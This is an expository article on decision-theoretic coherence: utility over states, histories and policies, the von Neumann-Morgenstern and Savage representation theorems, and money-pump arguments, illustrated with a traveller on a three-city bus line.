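# Coherent planning and utility functions over states, histories and policies

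## Agents, plans and what a utility function can be about

In decision theory and AI research, coherence is a property of an agent's choices taken together. An agent is coherent if there is a utility function, an assignment of numbers to outcomes, under which it always picks an option with the highest average utility. The definition excludes constant utility functions, which would make every option equally good and therefore every agent coherent. Economists use the idea to predict what people buy, and many philosophers treat it as a minimal standard of rational choice. Some AI researchers also expect very capable systems to behave like maximisers of some utility function, even if nobody built one into them.

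The definition does not specify what counts as an outcome. A traveller might care only about where her journey ends, about every place on the way, about the journey as a whole, or even about what she would have done at turnings she never reached. "Coherent" means something different in each case.

In decision theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that preferences obeying four axioms can be described by expected utility, and in 1954 Leonard Savage extended the approach to choices where the probabilities are not given. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, a talk at the Singularity Summit, gave a reason for machines to obey such axioms. He imagined someone who would rather be in San Francisco than in Palo Alto, in Berkeley than in San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than in Berkeley. That person drives in a circle, wasting time and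 energy, and a system able to rewrite itself has an incentive to remove such a flaw. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, developed the argument in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, where the circle runs through San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley at $50 a taxi ride, so a passenger pays $150 to end up where he started. A blog post in reply, *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), relabelled the cities F, J and B, added the option of staying put, and objected that whether the behaviour is incoherent depends on whether the outcomes are momentary states of the world or entire courses of events.

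### Three cities and two travellers

A simplified version of the circle is enough to define the terms. Three cities, F, J and B, lie on a one-way bus line. At each step a traveller either stays where she is or takes the only bus, which runs from F to J, from J to B and from B to F. Rides are free and the bus always arrives. The "loop traveller" always takes the bus. The "settler" takes the bus from F and B but stays in J.

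A *state* is a description of the world at one moment that contains enough detail to determine, together with the action taken, the probabilities of what happens next. In this example, the name of the city is enough. If passengers had to pay a fare to board the bus, the state would also have to include how much money the traveller has. If the driver turned away anyone who had already ridden three times, it would have to include a count of rides. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that a modeller can always fix an insufficient description by adding to the state, if necessary by including the entire past. How much a state contains is therefore partly the modeller's decision, and much of what follows depends on it.

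Savage used the word "state" differently. His "states of nature" are features of the world that the agent cannot control and is unsure about, such as whether it will rain. The city a traveller is in is not a state of nature, because she can travel to another.

A *Markov decision process*, the standard model of planning in AI, consists of states, *actions* (here, stay or ride) and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The model usually also includes a *reward*, a number for each state or each pair of state and action.

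A *history* is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. Many sources call this a "trajectory" instead, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, reserves "history" for what the agent has seen and done so far. Starting from F, the loop traveller's three-step history is F, J, B, F, and the settler's is F, J, J, J. These lists omit the actions because the cities determine them in this world. With two options at each of three steps, there are eight possible histories from F.

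A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the agent does in every situation it could meet, including those it never reaches. If a policy can depend only on the current city, there are again eight, because the agent either takes the bus or doesn't in each of three cities. If it can also depend on the path so far, three steps from F contain seven possible decision points (one at the start, two after the first step and four after the second), which makes 2⁷, or 128, policies. Any one journey passes through only three of those points. The choices at the other four can vary without changing the journey, so 2⁴, or 16, policies produce each history, and an observer of a single journey cannot tell them apart.

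### Outcomes, lotteries and expected utility

An *outcome* is whatever the agent's preferences are about, and the *outcome space* is the set of everything the utility function assigns a number to. Since actions rarely have certain results, an agent usually chooses a *lottery*, which is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. If the bus out of F broke down one time in ten, boarding it would be a lottery with a 0.9 chance of J and a 0.1 chance of F. A policy and the transition probabilities together determine a lottery over whole histories, so choosing a policy means choosing one of these lotteries.

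The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, gives the example of someone deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat that has an even chance of being seaworthy. Living on the boat has a utility of 200 if it is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, and staying at home has a utility of 100 either way. The boat's expected utility is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, so it is the better choice under the theory.

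A *preference* is a comparison between two options. An agent may prefer one to the other or be indifferent between them, but theorists disagree about whether it must do either, and about what a preference is. A view popular among economists is that preferences are just patterns of choice, and an observer infers a *revealed preference* from what the agent picks when both options are open to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. We know the loop traveller's preferences only from her choices, so we have to use the economists' sense for her.

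Thoma reports a rule from the philosopher James Joyce for how finely to describe an outcome. A description is too coarse if adding some circumstance to it would make the agent like the outcome more or less. For example, "A year on the boat, no storm damage" is too coarse for anyone who also cares about having enough money that year. The rule is sensible, but Thoma also explains its drawback. The axioms restrict only how preferences among outcomes fit together, so the more finely one divides the outcomes, the less the axioms may restrict what anybody does.

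### Value functions and the Bellman equation

An agent that plans has to judge a step by where it leads. The *value function* does this bookkeeping: for each state, it gives the best expected utility attainable from there onward. (Murphy also uses the term for what a particular policy earns, whether or not that policy is the best.) When utility is a sum of rewards, the values satisfy the *Bellman equation*:

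V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. One can read γ = 0.9 as a one-in-ten chance that the process ends at each step.

If a traveller receives a reward of 1 for each step she begins in J and nothing elsewhere, with γ = 0.9, then staying in J forever has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. F is one ride from J, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and B is two rides away, so its value is 8.1. These values satisfy the equation in all three cities. In J, staying yields 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and riding yields 1 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 8.29, so staying is better. In F and B, taking the bus is better. This is the settler's policy, which is therefore optimal for this reward.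 The loop traveller, starting from J, passes through it only every third step and collects about 3.7, so she is not maximising this reward, though she may be maximising another.

Each Bellman equation involves only a state and its neighbours, so one can find an error without checking the whole plan. If somebody overwrote the value of F with 12, the equation for F would fail, because its right-hand side would come to 10.8. *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, an online essay on this kind of planning, calls such a table of stored values "coherent" when all its local equations hold. This sense of the word applies to the agent's stored values, whereas the sense defined above applies to its policy.

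If only the final state matters, the equation is simpler because there are no rewards along the way. A state's value at the last moment is its utility, and its value at any earlier moment is the highest value the agent can reach one step later. A state's value therefore also depends on how many steps remain. Suppose ending in J has utility 1 and ending anywhere else has utility 0. With one step to go, F and J have value 1 and B has value 0, because the bus from B cannot reach J in time. With two steps to go, all three have value 1.

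### A description of choices

Describing the settler as maximising utility means only that her choices match those of a maximiser, not that she calculates anything. She might work out the values 10, 9 and 8.1 and compare them at every stop, or she might carry a card that reads "F: ride. J: stay. B: ride." The policy is the same either way, though no utility appears on the card. Thoma draws a related distinction between using expected utility theory to judge an action and using it to reach a decision. An action can be rational by the theory's standard even if the agent never used the theory, and people who are bad at estimating expected utilities may do better with rules of thumb.

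The description also fits more than one set of goals and beliefs. A traveller might want to live in B but have a map that swaps the names of J and B. She rides from F, stays in J believing it is B, and would take the bus out if she found herself in the real B. Her behaviour is the same as the settler's. Levine argues that the same behaviour is compatible with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world, and that nobody can recover both from behaviour alone without further assumptions.

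Philosophers disagree about how much a utility function derived from an agent's choices shows about the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* grant that the derived numbers need not be her real desires, and that a different formula might fit her psychology better, but still favour the expected-utility reading as the best explanation of her preferences. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, deny that such derivations can show what an agent's beliefs and utilities are. The sceptics have the stronger case about the settler, whose three choices could have come from either a calculation or a card.

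A settler who calculates and a settler with a card can act differently when circumstances change. If a direct train opens from B to J, the first takes it, because B is now worth 9 instead of 8.1, while the second keeps riding the bus through F. Levine's example is a thermostat rewired to an air conditioner. It chills the room it used to warm, and the colder the room gets, the more it runs the air conditioner. "Keeps the room at 20 degrees" was a fair description of the thermostat only while the wiring stayed the same. Predicting what an agent will do in a changed world requires some knowledge of its mechanism, which a utility function that fits its past choices does not provide.

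### Four things a utility could be attached to

The settler and the loop traveller each start from F and act for three steps. These examples contain four kinds of object that a utility function can assign values to.

| Utility attaches to | Loop traveller | Settler |
|---|---|---|
| the final state | F | J |
| each state passed through, then added up | J, B, F | J, J, J |
| the whole history | the journey F, J, B, F | the journey F, J, J, J |
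| the policy | ride from F, J and B | ride from F and B, stay in J |

Utility functions lower in the table can distinguish between more things. Someone who sits in F for three steps ends in the same city as the loop traveller, so a utility function over final states must give both the same value. Adding up a value for each city the traveller arrives in can distinguish between them, but without discounting, the sum ignores order. For example, a traveller who waits one step in F and then rides twice arrives in F, J and B. The loop traveller arrives in the same cities in the order J, B and F, so the two totals are equal whatever values the cities have. A utility function over histories can rank these two journeys differently.

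A utility function over histories cannot distinguish between policies that differ only in states they never reach. For example, a traveller might make the same choices as the settler in F and J but stay in B if she ever found herself there. Starting from F, neither of them reaches B, so their histories are identical. Only a utility function over policies can assign them different values.

The loop traveller could have stayed in F, but she rode to J. She could have stayed in J, but she rode to B, and from B she rode back to F. If each decision was a choice between two cities, she has revealed that she prefers J to F, B to J and F to B, which is Omohundro's circle. But when she boarded the bus in F, she was also choosing a journey that would continue to B and back to F. To decide whether she is coherent, one has to ask separately about final cities, cities passed through, journeys and policies,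 checking in each case whether any non-constant utility function over them makes riding forever her best option.

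## Theorems that turn preferences into a utility function

At the start of the twentieth century, many economists doubted that numerical utilities meant anything. Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" argued that someone who chooses tea over coffee reveals that she likes tea more, but that no choice could reveal that she likes it twice as much. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that this threatened the idea of expected utility, because expected utility is an average and so depends on the sizes of the numbers. If only their order is real, the ranking of risky options depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Frank Ramsey solved this problem in 1926, and von Neumann rediscovered a simpler version of the solution, which he published with Morgenstern in 1944. They considered choices between lotteries as well as between sure things.

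### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The theorem concerns one agent's preferences over all the lotteries on a fixed set of outcomes. "L is at least as good as M" means that she prefers L or is indifferent. The mixture pL + (1 − p)N is a lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise. The four axioms are:

- *Completeness*: for any lotteries L and M, L is at least as good as M, or M is at least as good as L, or both.
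- *Transitivity*: if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- *Independence*: L is at least as good as M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N is at least as good as pM + (1 − p)N, for any lottery N and any p between 0 and 1 (excluding both).
- *Continuity*: if she prefers L to M and M to N, then some mixture of L and N is better than M, and some other mixture of L and N is worse than M.

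Completeness requires the agent to rank all options. Independence means that if both options contain the same chance of N, that chance does not affect which is better. Continuity excludes outcomes so terrible that no improvement elsewhere could justify any risk of them, however small. Schwarz lists a fifth axiom, *reduction*, under which the agent cares only about the final probabilities, not how many stages a lottery has. Other authors build this into the definition of a lottery.

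Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

L is at least as good as M exactly when Σ L(x) u(x) ≥ Σ M(x) u(x),

where L(x) is the probability of outcome x under L, and the sums run over all outcomes. Each side is an expected utility.

### The construction with three cities

Suppose a traveller on the bus line cares only about where she ends up. She likes J best, then F, then B. Because the scale is arbitrary, we can give the best outcome, J, a utility of 1 and the worst, B, a utility of 0.

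To find F's utility, we offer her a choice between F for certain and a lottery that sends her to J with probability p and to B otherwise. She takes the lottery when p is close to 1 and F when p is close to 0. Suppose she is indifferent at p = 0.6. Then F gets a utility of 0.6, which is also the lottery's expected utility, 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.

Continuity guarantees that such a crossover point exists. Raising p always improves the lottery, so there is a probability p* below which every lottery is worse than F and above which none is. If the lottery at p* were worse than F, then by continuity a lottery with a slightly higher chance of J would also be worse, which contradicts the definition of p*. If it were better than F, a lottery with a slightly lower chance of J would also be better, which is again a contradiction. By completeness, she must therefore be indifferent between F and the lottery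 at p*.

Now consider two lotteries that include all three cities:

| Lottery | Chance of J | Chance of F | Chance of B | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.58 |

X has the higher expected utility, and the axioms imply that the traveller prefers it. She is indifferent between F and the 0.6 lottery, so by independence we can substitute that lottery for F without making X better or worse. The 0.2 chance of F becomes a 0.12 chance of J and a 0.08 chance of B. X is therefore as good as a 0.62 chance of J and a 0.38 chance of B. By the same substitution, Y is as good as a 0.58 chance of J and a 0.42 chance of B.

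These two simpler lotteries share a 0.58 chance of J and a 0.38 chance of B. They differ only in the remaining 0.04, where the first yields J and the second yields B. By independence, the shared part doesn't affect which lottery is better. Since J is better than B, the first lottery is better than the second. By transitivity, X is better than Y.

The same method works for any finite number of outcomes. We match each outcome with an equally preferred lottery between the best and worst outcomes, then replace each outcome with its matching lottery until only the best and worst remain. The total chance of the best outcome is then the weighted average of the matching probabilities. If we use those probabilities as utilities, this average is the expected utility, so ranking lotteries by expected utility is the same as ranking them by this chance.

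The traveller's ranking of the cities does not by itself determine whether she prefers X or Y. If she had been indifferent at 0.8 instead of 0.6, she would still have liked J best and B least, but X would have scored 0.66 and Y 0.74, so she would have preferred Y. Her preference switches when the utility of F passes two thirds. Choices between lotteries therefore reveal more than an order, at least for agents who obey the axioms, and this answers the ordinalists.

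The method also works for an outcome better than J. If a new bus ran to a seaside resort, and the traveller were indifferent between J for certain and an even chance of the resort or B, the resort would have a utility of 2.

### Scale, zero point and risk

The traveller's preferences did not require J to be worth 1 and B to be worth 0. If we had chosen 70 and 20 instead, F would have been worth 50, and the ranking of lotteries would have been the same. In general, if u describes an agent's preferences, so does a × u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does.

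Temperature scales work the same way. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so "twice as hot" depends on the scale, but ratios of differences don't. The gap between F and B is one and a half times the gap between J and F on both of the traveller's scales (0.6 against 0.4 on the first, 30 against 20 on the second).

Two people's utilities have no common unit or zero point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people with the same preferences over three holidays and over lotteries over those holidays. One may think the best holiday is wonderful while the other thinks it is only the least bad of the three, and their preferences don't reveal this difference.

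It is also unclear what the gaps between utilities measure. Suppose someone prefers £100 for certain to a 20% chance of £1,000. If £0, £100 and £1,000 have utilities of 0, 1 and 4, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8, which is less than the utility of the certain £100. Economists usually read such numbers as a sign that extra money matters less to someone who already has more. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* objects that a person could value every pound equally and still dislike risk. The construction yields the same numbers for both people, so we cannot tell from them which explanation is right.

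Some attitudes to risk do not fit any utilities for money. In a case devised by the economist Maurice Allais, an urn contains 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue. In the first choice, A pays £1,000 on green or blue, B pays £1,200 on green only, and neither pays anything on red. In the second choice, C and D are the same as A and B except that both also pay £1,000 on red. Many people choose B over A but C over D, because C guarantees £1,000. In each choice, the red balls pay the same under both options, so by independence they should not affect the preference, and anyone who prefers B to A should prefer D to C.

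### Savage's acts and states of nature

The traveller knew the probabilities in her lotteries, but people rarely know the chance of rain or of a bus breaking down. Savage's 1954 theorem derives such probabilities from choices. Savage replaced lotteries with *acts*, which assign a consequence to every state of nature, as in "J if it rains tomorrow, B if it doesn't".

If the traveller prefers this act to "J if a coin lands heads, B if it doesn't", she treats rain as more likely than heads, because the prizes are the same. Comparing rain with sequences of coin tosses measures her probability of rain more precisely. Ten tosses can produce 1,024 different sequences, and if she doesn't mind which sequence her prize depends on, she treats them as equally likely. Suppose she would rather bet on rain than on a set of 614 sequences, but would rather bet on a set of 615 than on rain. Her probability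 of rain is then between about 0.5996 and 0.6006, and longer sequences narrow the range further.

From preferences that satisfy Savage's axioms, one can recover a single probability function P and a utility function that is unique up to scale and zero point. The agent ranks each act f by

Σ P(s) × u(f(s)),

where s runs over the states of nature and f(s) is what the act yields in s. (With infinitely many states of nature, an integral may replace the sum.) His *sure-thing principle* does the work of independence: wherever two acts have the same consequence, that consequence does not affect which is better. He also assumes that the value of a consequence does not depend on the state of nature. Without this assumption, a willingness to bet on "J if it rains" could mean that the traveller expects rain, or that she likes J better in the rain.

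The theorem needs preferences over a very large set of acts, some of which make no sense. Schipper's *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* (2016) illustrates this with someone who can own a firm or not, where either choice may lead to $100 or to nothing. A state of nature specifies what each choice would lead to, so there are four states. Assigning $100 or nothing to each state gives 16 acts. Only four are coherent in Schipper's sense, meaning that they never yield a consequence in a state where neither choice would produce it. One of the other twelve pays $100 in every state, including the one where both choices lead to nothing. The economist Robert Aumann raised the problem in a 1971 letter to Savage, using the example of an act that yields sunshine if it rains and rain otherwise.

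Schwarz thinks nobody could seriously regard some of Savage's axioms as requirements of rationality. They are better understood as conditions that make the measurement possible. An agent could have sensible beliefs and desires without having an opinion about Aumann's act.

States of nature differ from the states of a decision process, such as the city the traveller is in. Suppose a bus leaves each of the three cities at each of three steps, and any of the buses may break down. A state of nature is then a complete list of which of the nine buses will break down, so there are 2⁹, or 512, states of nature. A policy and a state of nature together determine her whole journey, so in Savage's terms her policy can be an act and her history its consequence.

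### Bolker and Jeffrey's propositions

In the 1960s, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory that does not treat acts, states of nature and consequences as separate kinds of thing. Their agent ranks *propositions*, such as "it rains", "I end up in J" or "I board the bus". Preferring one proposition to another roughly means preferring to learn that the first is true. Aumann's act causes no difficulty, because sunshine in the rain is a contradiction and Jeffrey's agent does not rank contradictions.

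The utility of a proposition, which Jeffrey called its desirability, is an average over the ways it could be true. If S₁, …, Sₙ are exclusive possibilities that cover every case, then

U(A) = Σ U(A and Sᵢ) × P(Sᵢ given A).

Suppose the traveller, whose utilities are 1, 0.6 and 0, has a 90% chance of reaching J if she boards the bus in F, and otherwise stays in F. "I board the bus" then has a desirability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. These weights are probabilities given that she boards, whereas Savage uses the same probabilities for every act. Jeffrey's formula therefore applies directly even if boarding with her luggage makes a breakdown more likely, while Savage would first have to describe states of nature that her choice does not affect.

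Bolker and Jeffrey's axioms again include completeness, transitivity and a continuity condition. They also include an averaging condition: if two propositions cannot both be true and one is better than the other, then "one or the other is true" ranks between them. Their theorem yields a probability function and a desirability function, but the preferences often do not determine either uniquely.

Suppose two agents care only about whether some news is good or bad. The first gives good and bad news probabilities of 1/2 each, with desirabilities of 1 and −1. The second gives good news a probability of 3/4 and a desirability of 2/3, and bad news a probability of 1/4 and a desirability of −2. If both agents split their probabilities for good and bad news among more detailed possibilities in the same proportions, they rank every proposition in the same order, even though the second is much more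 optimistic.

A remedy is to ask the agents which propositions they consider more likely, as well as which they prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes cite a 1964 result by Villegas that two probability functions that rank all propositions in the same order are identical if every possibility can be divided into smaller ones. However, this remedy requires evidence about beliefs as well as preferences.

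### Compressing an agent's choices

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reads the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem as a result about data compression. One way to record an agent's preferences among N outcomes is to list which option the agent picks from every pair. That takes N(N − 1)/2 entries, or 4,950 for 100 outcomes. If the preferences are transitive, the same information fits in 100 numbers, one per outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes.

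A list of pairwise choices between lotteries would never end, because even three outcomes allow infinitely many lotteries. If the agent obeys the axioms, N numbers are still enough, because anyone can calculate the expected utilities of two lotteries and compare them. (As Shah concedes, writing a number down exactly may take infinitely many digits.)

An agent's preferences can be compressed into a utility function only if they satisfy the axioms. The choices that many people make in Allais's case violate the axioms, so no list containing one number for each sum of money can reproduce them. If the agent always knew what would happen, independence and continuity would restrict nothing, and the numbers would only rank the outcomes. Shah concludes that the theorem adds very little to a prediction of which outcomes an agent will pursue. It provides a short way to write down the agent's preferences,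 but one has to know them first.

### Why maximising adds no advice

The philosopher James Dreier argued in *Rational preference* (1996) that the only useful advice in "maximise expected utility" is to obey the axioms. An agent whose preferences violate the axioms has no utility function to maximise, and one whose preferences satisfy them already ranks her options by expected utility. He therefore considered the phrase misleading, since it sounds like advice to find some quantity and get as much of it as possible.

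Dreier's point depends on utility being whatever the construction produces. Suppose instead that we could measure the strength of the traveller's desires directly, and found 0 for B, 50 for F and 100 for J. She is indifferent between F and a 0.6 chance of J, though the average strength of desire for that lottery is 60. She satisfies the axioms and maximises expected utility in the constructed sense, but does not maximise the average strength of her desires. Advising her to do so would mean advising her to change her choices. Schwarz therefore treats the claim that the constructed function is the agent's true utility function as a separate premise of the argument for maximising expected utility.

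A constructed utility function can help an agent who is undecided about some options. The traveller may find it easy to compare F with a simple lottery but hard to compare X with Y, and the 0.6 from the easy comparison gives her the answer to the hard one. She has a reason to accept that answer only if she has a reason to accept the axioms.

### What counts as an outcome, and which outcomes are better

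The theorem applies to any set of outcomes. Levine states it for a finite set and gives complete trajectories as an example. The three-city construction used final cities as outcomes. If the outcomes were instead the eight three-step histories that start in F, the same steps would give each history a number, and two histories that end in the same city could have different numbers. The axioms give no reason to prefer either set of outcomes.

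The choice of what counts as an outcome can determine whether an agent satisfies the axioms. The economist Mark Machina imagined a mother with one treat to give to her daughter Abbie or her son Ben. She would rather toss a coin than give it directly to either child. If the outcomes are "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it", her preferences violate independence, because the utility of the toss is the average of the utilities of those two outcomes and cannot exceed both. If "Abbie gets it after a fair toss" is a separate outcome, the conflict disappears.

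Joyce's rule for describing outcomes supports the finer description here, because the mother cares about fairness. But Dreier noted that if outcomes can differ in what else was on offer, nobody's choices can reveal intransitive preferences. In *Rational preference*, he suggested asking people whether they really distinguish between the outcomes in that way. That is sensible, but then we can no longer tell from choices alone whether someone obeys the axioms.

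The axioms also allow any ranking of the outcomes. If we assign any numbers to the outcomes and rank lotteries by their expected value, the resulting preferences satisfy all four axioms. The preferences of a traveller who likes B best therefore satisfy the axioms, as do those of a traveller who likes J best or one who is indifferent between all three cities. The indifferent traveller's utility function is constant, giving each city the same number. Because the axioms allow constant utility functions, the definition of coherence excludes them.

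### Preferences at one moment and behaviour over time

Richard Ngo observed in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* that the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms concern an agent's preferences at a single moment, and that most of those preferences are hypothetical because only one of the outcomes can happen. The number for F came from the traveller's attitudes to many lotteries, but if she accepted one she would end up in J or B, and her next choice would start from there. Her preferences could also have changed by then. In Ngo's example, someone who has won $1,000,000 probably cares less about other cash prizes than before.

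Hypothetical preferences are hard to infer from observed choices. Schwarz points out that a single choice doesn't show whether someone preferred the chosen option or was indifferent and picked at random. Making the offer can also change what the person believes. His example is a gamble that yields peace in Syria if the number of stars is even and the ability to play the piano if it is odd. Anyone who took that offer seriously would come to believe that at least one of the two was about to come true.

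Even if an observer knew the traveller's preferences at every moment, the axioms would not prevent her from going round in circles. Suppose her utilities for the three cities depend on where she is:

| Where she is | Utility of F | Utility of J | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| J | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

Each row is a complete utility function, so her preferences satisfy all four axioms at every stop. But her favourite city is always the next one, so if she treats each ride as settling where she ends up, she will ride from F to J to B and back to F. She makes the same choices as Omohundro's driver, but she doesn't violate transitivity because, unlike him, she never holds all three preferences at once.

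Conclusions about behaviour over time require an assumption about how preferences at different moments fit together. For example, one could assume that the traveller chooses a whole policy at the start and carries it out. The axioms would then apply once, to lotteries over histories. Ngo considered two other definitions of coherence over time. One is for momentary states, with fixed utilities and choices in line with the Bellman equations, and the other is for entire courses of events. He later noted that he was no longer confident that these definitions were useful, though he still broadly agreed with the argument.

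*The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, an online essay, also separates the question of how to evaluate a gamble from the question of how choices made before receiving information relate to choices made after, though it points to theorems that limit how the answers can be combined. Money-pump arguments defend the axioms by showing how an agent who violates them can lose through a series of trades, and they depend on answers to both questions.

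## Money pumps and whether avoiding loss forces the axioms

A *dominated plan* is a plan that another available plan beats in some respect the agent cares about and matches in all others. Anyone who pays to travel in a circle follows one, because she could have stayed where she was and kept her money. Money-pump arguments use such losses to defend the axioms of expected utility. For capable agents, the argument runs:

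1. If an agent violates an axiom, there is some sequence of offers in which it will follow a dominated plan.
2. A competent agent does not follow dominated plans.
3. Therefore, a competent agent obeys the axioms.

In 2007, Omohundro tried to derive the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem from the absence of such vulnerabilities instead of assuming its axioms. Yudkowsky defended the same idea in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson tried to defend all four axioms this way, though for continuity he found only something close to a money pump.

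The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the two premises, because an agent could violate an axiom and never meet the offers that would exploit it. To close this gap, Gustafsson adds the principle that if certain preferences would force someone to be irrational in even one possible situation, then someone with those preferences is irrational in every situation. He argues that rationality shouldn't be a matter of luck. That may be right for a theory of rationality, but a prediction about a machine needs other support, such as evidence that the machine will meet such offers or that its designers will test it on them.

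### Three fares, fruit and lives

Suppose a traveller in city F has Omohundro's circular preferences, preferring J to F, B to J and F to B. If she will pay Yudkowsky's $50 fare each time to reach the city she prefers, a taxi driver can take her to J, then B, then back to F, leaving her $150 poorer.

The agent would be safe from a money pump if her preferences were too weak for her to give anything up to satisfy them. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that anyone who prefers one option to another would give up at least a little of something she cares about, not necessarily money, to get the preferred option. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the time the agent spends going round the cycle of trades.

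*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* extends the argument from rankings to quantities. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she would have done better not to trade, however much she likes oranges. No fixed exchange rate fits her trades, because she gave 4 apples for each orange and later accepted only 2 and 3 apples for an orange.

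Yudkowsky applies this to a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. Suppose he spends $1.2 million to save two lives and turns down a programme that would have saved three for the same amount. He could have moved the money and saved one more person. If no such improvement is possible, his decisions fit a single price per life, even if he finds the idea of such a price repugnant. (The fit is only approximate when some programmes are too large for what remains of the budget.)

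Probabilities must also be consistent to avoid a sure loss. Someone who thinks heads has a probability of 0.6 and tails 0.7 will swap an apple for a bet that pays 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 on tails, because she expects the bet to pay 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. However the coin lands, she ends up with 0.8 apples, a loss of 0.2.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that these are illustrations, not proofs. They also depend on the assumption that the agent cares only about the end result, such as how much fruit she has or how many people survive. A traveller who enjoyed the taxi rides, for example, would not have wasted her money.

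### How foresight stops the taxi driver

The driver makes his $150 only if the traveller treats each ride as the last choice she will make. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, an online essay, objects that an agent could consider the whole sequence of offers. Gustafsson accepts this objection to the simple pump. He also insists that the agent must know all the offers in advance, since losing to someone who knows more than you is not necessarily a sign of irrationality.

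Suppose the traveller knows that the driver will make at most three offers, in the order above, and will leave as soon as she refuses one. She can use *backward induction*, which means predicting her last choice first and using that prediction to make the earlier ones. In B, with $100 already spent, she would pay another $50 to reach F. Accepting the ride from J to B would therefore leave her in F, $150 down, whereas refusing it would leave her in J, $50 down. She prefers the second outcome, so she would refuse. The first offer is therefore a choice between staying in F for nothing and going to J for $50, and she accepts it. She takes only one ride and prefers the result to staying in F, even after paying $50, so she loses nothing by her own standards.

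Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, defended a pump that works against people who reason like this. With the three cities, a version from Gustafsson's book looks like this:

- The driver offers to go away for $50. If the traveller pays, she stays in F and hears no more from him.
- If she refuses, he offers a free ride to B, and leaves once he has taken her there.
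- If she refuses that too, he offers a free ride to J. If she turns this down as well, she stays in F.

She would accept the ride to J, because she prefers J to F. When he offers B, she is therefore choosing between B and J, and she would take B. So when he asks for $50, her choice is between F with $50 less and B. She prefers F even at that price, so she pays. She could have stayed in F for nothing by refusing all three offers.

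This design avoids a weakness in earlier pumps against agents with foresight. Those pumps required the agent to trust her future judgement even at points she could reach only by choosing irrationally. That is an odd requirement, since an irrational choice would give her a reason to doubt her judgement. Here, every choice that backward induction recommends ends the dealings with the driver, so Gustafsson can argue by contradiction. If the traveller could reach the offer of J without an irrational choice, she would accept it, but then refusing B just before would have been irrational. She therefore cannot rationally reach the offer of J. By the same reasoning, she cannot rationally reach the offer of B, so she has to pay at the start.

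If the agent would keep the same preferences after a series of tiny payments, Gustafsson can add enough stages to make her pay over $1,000,000. Paying is sensible, given what she expects herself to do later. He blames the preferences that keep her from trusting herself to stay in F.

Preferences can violate transitivity without forming a circle of strict preferences. Someone might be indifferent between one and two lumps of sugar in her coffee, and between two and three, because she can't taste the difference, yet prefer three lumps to one. Charging a cent for each extra lump turns this into a circle of strict preferences. She prefers one lump for nothing to two lumps for a cent, and two lumps for a cent to three lumps for two cents, because the extra cent breaks each tie. But she still prefers three lumps for two cents to one lump for nothing.

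The step from indifference to preference is questionable. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of someone who is indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and stays indifferent if the Boston trip costs $1. Saying that the dollar must break the tie assumes a special case of transitivity. Gustafsson has another argument for transitivity, based on gambles over the three options, but it also assumes completeness, which needs a separate money-pump argument.

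### A pump for independence

Yudkowsky illustrates independence with a version of Allais's case. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning cut in half, so these preferences violate independence.

In Yudkowsky's pump, a player gets nothing if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, her prize depends on a switch. "Safe" gives her $1 million, and "risky" gives her a 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts at safe. Before the toss, she pays a cent to move it to risky, because she prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If the coin lands tails, she pays another cent to move it back, because she prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million.

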